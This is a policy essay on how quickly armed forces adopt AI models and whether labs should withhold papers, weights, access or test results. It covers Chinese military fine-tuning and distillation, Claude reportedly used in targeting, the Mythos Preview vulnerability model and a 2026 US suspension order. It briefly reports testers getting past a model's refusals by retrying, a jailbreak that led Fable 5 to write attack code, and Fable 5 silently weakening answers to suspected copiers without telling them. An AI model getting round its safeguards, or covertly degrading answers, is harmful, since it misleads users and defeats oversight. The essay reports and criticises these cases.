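Adaptation is cheap because the laboratory can leave almost all of the model alone. Chinese researchers have used a method called low-rank adaptation. Most of a language model consists of large tables of numbers, or matrices. The method keeps an original matrix *W* fixed and adds the product of two thin ones:

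*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

Suppose *W* has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, or 25 million numbers. If *B* has 5,000 rows and 8 columns, and *A* has 8 rows and 5,000 columns, together they contain 80,000 numbers, about 0.3% as many as *W*. The laboratory trains only those 80,000, and the model keeps its general knowledge of language while it learns military terms.

Using an existing model also saves a lot of hardware. DeepSeek trained V3, the model it developed R1 from, on 2,048 chips, according to its technical report. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips to support research with a smaller DeepSeek model and one of Alibaba's. American export controls cover the H100, so even sixteen may be hard to get, but a laboratory can get sixteen through an intermediary far more easily than two thousand.

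Armies can also use a released model without the tacit knowledge needed to train one, and licences do little to stop them. Meta's terms prohibited military use of Llama, but Meta had few ways to enforce them once anyone could get a copy.

Even if a company keeps its model's trained parameters private, a rival can shorten its lag by training its own model on the better one's answers, a method called distillation. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which found that military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in this way. A joint report by the China committee and House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also attributes much of China's apparent progress in AI to capabilities extracted from American models. Distillation is slower than downloading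 a model, since someone has to collect the answers and train on them, but it also avoids much of the original work.

A paper is more useful to a country whose companies can train their own models. Chinese developers had the transformer paper, the engineers and enough chips, and the PLA's documented interest shifted from Llama to Chinese models within about a year. Armed forces in countries without such companies gain much more from downloadable models than from papers.

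An army that downloads a model still needs military data, secure networks and trained users. PLA specialists whom Cheung and Lau cite thought R1 too large for small autonomous vehicles. They found that V3 sometimes gave dangerous tactical advice, such as overly aggressive target assignments. Other Chinese evaluators complained of uneven response times and of tests too small to support firm conclusions. Armies can try a released model sooner, but they still have to solve these problems before they can depend on it.

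### From trial to routine use

Project Maven shows how long AI research can take to reach armed forces. The programme began in 2017 and was still moving to permanent homes in the Defense Department in October 2022, a delay one official blamed on Congress (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*). By September 2026, the Maven Smart System had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, according to the Pentagon's AI chief (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). That was nine years after the programme began and fourteen years after the breakthrough in image recognition. By then Maven did much more than find objects in drone footage, so part of the nine years went into building a different and larger product.

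Language models entered American military operations partly through Maven, a platform made by the software company Palantir. Claude was among the few models available in classified settings, largely because Palantir had built it into Maven, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. TechSpot also reports that the military used Claude in 2026 during the conflict with Iran and in an operation against the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Punto Informatico's *Il Pentagono vuole modelli AI addestrati con dati militari* reports that these uses included analysing satellite and drone data, choosing targets in Iran and planning Maduro's capture.

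This clearly counts as first operational use, and it is much stronger evidence than a procurement notice. But "choosing targets" could mean that Claude proposed them, ranked a list that people had drawn up, or summarised reports for officers who then decided. The public accounts do not show which of these Claude did, or whether the operations would have gone differently without it.

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Oracle, SpaceX and Reflection. Officials gave little detail about how forces would use the tools, according to *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and other 5 tech companies* (Financial Express). The agreements show that the department wanted these models in authorised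 operational use, but whether units came to depend on them could only become clear later.

### Does adoption still take decades?

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how far an organisation must change to use it. Aircraft carriers spread to few countries because they were expensive and navies had to learn a new way of fighting. On this account, an innovation that is cheap and fits existing habits should spread quickly.

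An open-weight language model is cheap to try. An army can use one to draft reports with little reorganisation, but letting it direct a group of drones requires new training, new rules of command and a way to detect its mistakes. Horowitz's theory therefore predicts many early trials of AI but slow adoption of the uses that would change how armies fight.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI's effects on the economy to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to change how they work. The last step is the slowest, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly left military AI out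 of their analysis, so the events of 2026 cannot refute it. But people who expect armies to adopt AI just as slowly often use the same reasoning.

The Chinese record fits that expectation fairly well so far. Cheung and Lau call the adoption of DeepSeek "nascent". Chinese police, who face fewer technical obstacles than soldiers in the field, mostly use it for basic tasks such as drafting documents. In January 2026, a year after DeepSeek released R1, the PLA was still asking for servers that could run DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system.

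The American record fits the slow-adoption argument less well. Target selection is about as dangerous a task as an organisation can give to software, and the US military reportedly used a commercial language model for it about three years after the public first saw the model. Garcia and Katirai also cite reports of lethal AI-guided drones in Ukraine and of Israeli software that generated lists of people to kill in Gaza. Armies at war seem more willing to take such risks, because commanders who fear losing have a reason to accept errors that a hospital or a bank would not. The slow-adoption argument is a much better guide to when an army will have reorganised itself around AI than to when AI will first help to kill someone.

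Early in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company objected to the use of its models for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons without human oversight. In September the department expected to move all its classified AI work to other models by October, about five months after it had signed the new agreements, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Replacing Anthropic's Claude would have taken years if each new model needed as long as Maven had.

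Unclassified work changed at a similar pace. The Pentagon introduced GenAI.mil, its general AI platform, in December 2025. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini there on 31 August 2026, almost nine months later. That was slow for a consumer app but very fast compared with Maven's first five years. The military had already connected the data, secured the networks and trained people to use the software. A better model can now reuse most of that work, so Maven's nine years are probably a poor guide to how long the next model will take.

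## Should AI results be held back when military use is near?

Armed forces have begun trying AI models within months of their release, so a company that finishes a new model has little time to consider how soldiers or intelligence services could use it. The company can hold back four things: a paper on how it trained the model, the trained weights (the model's parameters), access to the model running on its own computers, and the results of tests of the model's abilities. The arguments for secrecy are much stronger for some of these than for others.

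| Held back | What a rival gains if the company releases it | Can the company take it back? | Who loses most from secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper on a training method | A shortcut to a similar model, if the rival has chips and engineers | No | Outside researchers |
| Weights | The model itself, with safeguards the rival can remove | No | People who study models or need to run them privately |
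| Access to a running model | Use of the model, within its safeguards | Yes, apart from what users have already done | Customers, including those who repair software |
| Test results | A guide to which model can do what | No | Buyers, critics and other governments |

Released weights are the hardest to control. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that anyone can copy them and run them where nobody is watching. When one open-weight model refused some hacking tasks, the institute's testers got past the refusals by trying a few more times. A company that sells only access to its model can watch for misuse, ban users and switch the model off.

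In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. It published a paper on the model but withheld the full model's weights, releasing only a small version with less than a tenth of the parameters. Its main concern was that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation, not military purposes. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, almost nine months after the announcement. But the paper had already enabled two recent graduates of Brown University to train and release their own copy within six months, using about $50,000 worth of computing.

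OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That is weak support for the delay, because GPT-2's writing may have been too poor to be worth misusing.

### The case for wartime secrecy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for restriction in his June 2024 essay series, Situational Awareness. He thought American companies could build artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that matches people at most intellectual work, by about 2027. Such software could then do AI research itself and quickly produce something far more capable. He expected this more capable software to decide any military competition, and wanted the secrets behind it protected like the plans of a nuclear submarine.

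He thought methods needed protection years before weights did. Stealing the weights of GPT-4, then a leading model, would have done little for China. But companies were already developing the methods they would use to build AGI, and he predicted they would leak the most important ones within 12 to 24 months. Protecting the weights would also take years, because companies would have to redesign data centres and vet staff, so they had to start before the weights were worth stealing.

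Aschenbrenner roughly estimated that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by half an order of magnitude, or a factor of about 3.2, each year. At that rate, a country that missed four years of improvements would need 100 times as much computing to train an equally good model. He also guessed that American export controls on chips raised Chinese laboratories' computing costs perhaps threefold. On his figures, keeping a year of improvements secret would hinder those laboratories about as much as the chip controls do.

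Aschenbrenner argued that security is worth having even if it slows research, because a country has no lead if spies take everything its laboratories discover. Laboratories that work at 90% of full speed and keep their results secret would still give the country a lead. A single company has little reason to accept the slower pace, because the slowdown hurts the company while the whole country benefits. He also thought secrecy was feasible, because only dozens of people need to know the details of any one method, and trading firms already protect secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation.

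He wanted the lead partly for safety. A government that was a year or two ahead could slow down while researchers learned to control the new systems, but one that was only a month or two ahead would probably rush. This part of the argument depends on the leading country using its lead to slow down, which secrecy alone would not ensure.

### Is fission a good comparison?

Aschenbrenner's main historical example is Fermi's carbon measurement. He accepts the older view that keeping it secret doomed the German nuclear project, but Germany's graphite was impure, and knowing Fermi's result would not have made it purer.

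Frisch and Peierls's calculation of how small a uranium bomb could be would have been a better example, because it was a single insight that German physicists apparently never had. An AI laboratory that had a comparable insight would have a good reason to hide it.

Such a secret would probably be harder to keep in AI. Few physicists in 1940 were looking for the Frisch–Peierls result, while thousands of people at competing companies are looking for better ways to train models. They can also use each other's products to learn that an improvement is possible and sometimes to get clues about how it works.

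The comparison with fission understates the danger for model weights. Soviet engineers needed years to copy the American plutonium bomb, even with a detailed description of it. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough computers to run it.

A good test of Aschenbrenner's argument came soon after he wrote. He had listed reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, among the methods companies were developing for the next generation of models. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason through problems at length, but it kept the details of the training secret. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* points out that DeepSeek released R1 four months later. DeepSeek also published its method, so OpenAI's secrecy could no longer keep other companies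 from learning how to train such a model.

Aschenbrenner could answer that OpenAI had never adopted the security he wanted. Outsiders can't tell how much DeepSeek worked out for itself and how much it learned from leaks or from o1's answers. Better security might have lengthened the four months considerably if DeepSeek relied mostly on leaks, but guards and vetting would have done very little if it made the discovery independently.

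### The case for openness

If rivals catch up within months anyway, secrecy may do more harm to everyone else than to them. Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* makes this argument about computer security. AI could favour defenders, but only if as many of them as possible have the best tools, even if some attackers get them too. A programmer who repairs a flaw that AI found in widely used software protects everyone who installs the repair.

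Outside researchers also lose, because they can't check claims about a model they can't examine. When Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in June 2026, the model limited its answers to users suspected of trying to copy Anthropic's technology, without telling them. Anthropic apologised two days later. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who argued that concentrating such abilities in a few hands slows scientific progress. Hiding the restriction made it worse, because a researcher who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may draw the wrong conclusion from an experiment. An open refusal would have protected the technology about as well.

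Releasing weights lets people run a model privately, adapt it and rely on it without fearing that the maker will change or withdraw it. AISI's researchers also need weights for some of their safety work. But a mistaken release can't be undone, and defenders can use a six-month delay, so the prospect of rivals catching up in that time is a poor reason to release a dangerous model today.

### Mythos Preview

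Anthropic made that choice on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another flaw was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

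The lag to harmful use would have been close to zero. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, Anthropic engineers with no security training could ask the model in the evening for a way into a system and have a working attack the next morning. More than 99% of the flaws the model had found had not been fixed at the time of the announcement.

Anthropic therefore gave access to eleven large partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It described flaws publicly only after the software's makers had repaired them. For many of the unrepaired flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the full description. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but once the description is public, anyone can use the hash to check that Anthropic had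 already written it in April.

By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations and reported that the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and repairing flaws rather than finding them. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations would need such tools, so at most roughly one in a thousand had access. Giving access to this small share did more good than its size suggests, because a few organisations maintain code that millions of people use, but it did little for a hospital that had written its own software.

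Publishing a security fix can help attackers before it helps users. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes a test of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. For six releases of the Firefox browser, the model turned public security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The time to defence therefore lasts until users install the fix.

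Anthropic had tied a general release to better safeguards rather than to repair of the flaws. On 2 June it wrote that, as far as it knew, no developer yet had strong enough safeguards. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public with what it called its strongest safeguards ever, and gave trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. The public had waited nine weeks for a model of this class. Outsiders can't easily assess Anthropic's change of position, because the company both set the condition and decided when it had been met.

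### The June order

On 12 June, three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes the order as an export licence requirement. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

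Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards. With it, Fable 5 identified several software flaws and in one case wrote code demonstrating an attack. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration.

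If those tests were right, the order restricted an ability that was already widely available. The order would then have failed the Corson Panel's fourth condition, that the United States and equally careful friendly countries be the only sources. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government did not publish its own evidence.

The government also had a better argument than the Amazon report suggests. Only safeguards kept Fable 5's public users from using the abilities of Mythos 5, and Anthropic itself thought someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. An official who saw the safeguards fail within three days, even slightly, could reasonably have wanted time to investigate. A pause in access can also be reversed, unlike the release of weights. But this pause also stopped American defenders from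 using the models while they were trying to repair software before attackers had similar tools.

The restrictions lasted 18 days. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the order on 30 June. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models. DW reports that officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

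The dispute led Anthropic and several other companies to start drafting a common scale for jailbreaks. It has four criteria:

1. how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
2. how many kinds of attack it helps with
3. how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
4. how easily others can find it

Anthropic describes the last two as measures of how quickly a jailbreak could become a real problem. The lag is therefore one of several considerations, as in Tucker's scheme for biology and chemistry. A technique that works immediately but offers nothing new would score high on speed and low on gain, which is roughly how Anthropic saw the Amazon jailbreak.

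Nobody outside the government can say whether its own test is similar. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary system that lets officials see certain models before anyone else, but the threshold for which models it covers is classified. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that decisions about access are moving out of open politics. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found that by mid-October the government had still not published its framework for reviewing models. Companies can hardly plan for a threshold they don't know, and critics cannot tell whether the expected time to harmful use plays any part in it.

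Anthropic's rules for access now depend more on who the user is than on the date. In October it introduced three levels of access for security professionals, who must show that they qualify before using its models with fewer restrictions.

### Test results and research papers

The American government has also limited what the public learns about models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models before release and used to publish many of its assessments. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that in June officials told it to stop publishing them while they implemented the executive order. Its internal testing continued, and it still published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released that month.

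That assessment reported that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow help with developing cyberattacks. An attacker could learn from this which model to download, and a bank could learn what its attackers may soon be using. The warning was probably more useful to the bank, since anyone could download GLM-5.2 and discover this in an afternoon. With a closed model, however, the company can fix a weakness in the safeguards before others learn of it, so testers can publish the model's general level of ability and temporarily withhold detailed instructions for getting past the safeguards.

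Laboratories have their own reasons for publishing less. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on strategic papers about generative AI. Security was a clearer reason for Google's decision to withhold quantum circuits in March 2026 and for the silence about the cryptographic weaknesses found by December.

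A company that delays papers to protect its profits will hold back the methods most useful to competitors. Some of these may have military uses, but the company would just as readily hold back a technique that halves the cost of answering customers' questions. Outsiders can't tell whether a paper was delayed to protect profits or to prevent military use unless the company explains its decision, and a company has little reason to admit that it delayed a safety result for commercial advantage.

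### How much time does restriction buy?

The gap between closed and open-weight models gives a rough answer. It is the time between a company introducing an ability and the release of a matching model that anyone can download. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarises calculations by the researcher Sebastian Raschka, who compared models released between May 2024 and December 2026 on one fixed index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which the closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

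On the day Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, however, it was only 64 days behind. The gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so an estimate depends on when it is made. Raschka's figures at release also vary between models: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. Epoch AI calculated an average overall gap of four months for the first part of 2026.

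The gap may be longer in cybersecurity than overall. Epoch AI put the cybersecurity gap at six to seven months in October 2026. AISI had found a gap of four to seven months for models it tested in the middle of the year, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. But CAISI found a shorter gap in cybersecurity for GLM-5.2, which matched a closed model about six months older in overall ability and one only about four months older in cybersecurity. The difference between the overall and cybersecurity gaps may therefore come partly from the choice of tests.

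Mythos Preview allows a more direct check. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, while Mythos Preview had built 56. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a shorter gap than Epoch AI's six to seven months. But this was one test, run by a company that competes with Z.ai and has warned about the model, so it does not overturn the longer estimate for cybersecurity as a whole.

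These gaps are only a guide to how much time withholding a model gains. A company that keeps a model private may gain more time, because rivals cannot train their own models on its answers. It may gain less if another closed laboratory releases something similar first. In April, Digital Watch repeated reports that OpenAI was about six months behind Anthropic in offensive cyber abilities. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 that month, and AISI counts both that model and Mythos Preview among the largest jumps it has seen. A foreign intelligence service could also match a withheld model secretly, and the published gap would then be too long.

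Suppose an open-weight model will match a new closed one after six months, and defenders need nine months to find and repair the flaws the new model exposes. If the company releases the model without safeguards, attackers can use it for nine months before the defence is ready. If the company first gives it only to defenders, that period falls to three months. Six months of secrecy is therefore very useful when defenders can repair most of the flaws in that time. It is much less useful if the defence takes ten years, unless companies can keep extending the delay.

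### Forecasts that differ by decades

Aschenbrenner's case for secrecy about methods depends on AGI arriving soon. Within two months, Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that Aschenbrenner's 2027 forecast rested on assumptions that needed much more scrutiny. Models have improved rapidly since then, which makes the 2027 date look more plausible than it did to many critics at the time, but a regulator in 2024 had to choose without knowing how fast they would improve.

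Surveys would not have settled the matter. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2,778 researchers surveyed in late 2023 gave a 10% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. When researchers were asked instead about automating every occupation, which is nearly the same thing, the 50% date was 2116. A similar survey a year earlier had put the 50% date for all tasks at 2060.

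| Rule for withholding a training method | Late 2022 survey | Late 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance of AGI within 10 years | Publish | Publish |
| Even chance of AGI within 30 years | Publish (38 years away) | Withhold (24 years away) |

Here "AGI" means machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Whether a rule withholds papers depends as much on its threshold as on the forecast. Under the 30-year rule, the decision would have reversed in a single year, although the methods in the papers were no more or less dangerous. In late 2023, the same survey that would have allowed publication under the 10-year rule would also have led to withholding under a rule that applied whenever there was a 10% chance of AGI within five years.

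None of these dates is a date of military use. Armed forces might use AI decisively, particularly in cyberattacks, before machines can do every task, or they might take years to adopt such machines once they exist. So someone who expects AGI in 2047 could still have good reason in 2026 to restrict an AI model that can hack.

Forecasts over months are easier to correct. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview on one difficult test in about two months. One model's result on one test does not refute a forecast about many companies and a whole class of models, but it would have been a good reason to speed up repairs. Testers can measure the gap again with each new model, whereas nobody could check a forecast for 2047 in time to change a decision made today.

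A fixed publication delay does not depend on a long-range forecast. If a laboratory always publishes its methods six months late, a rival that relies on those papers stays six months behind, whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2047. The lead shrinks if the rival can find the methods itself in four months, as DeepSeek may have done with R1. University researchers who cannot rediscover the methods would still wait the full six months.
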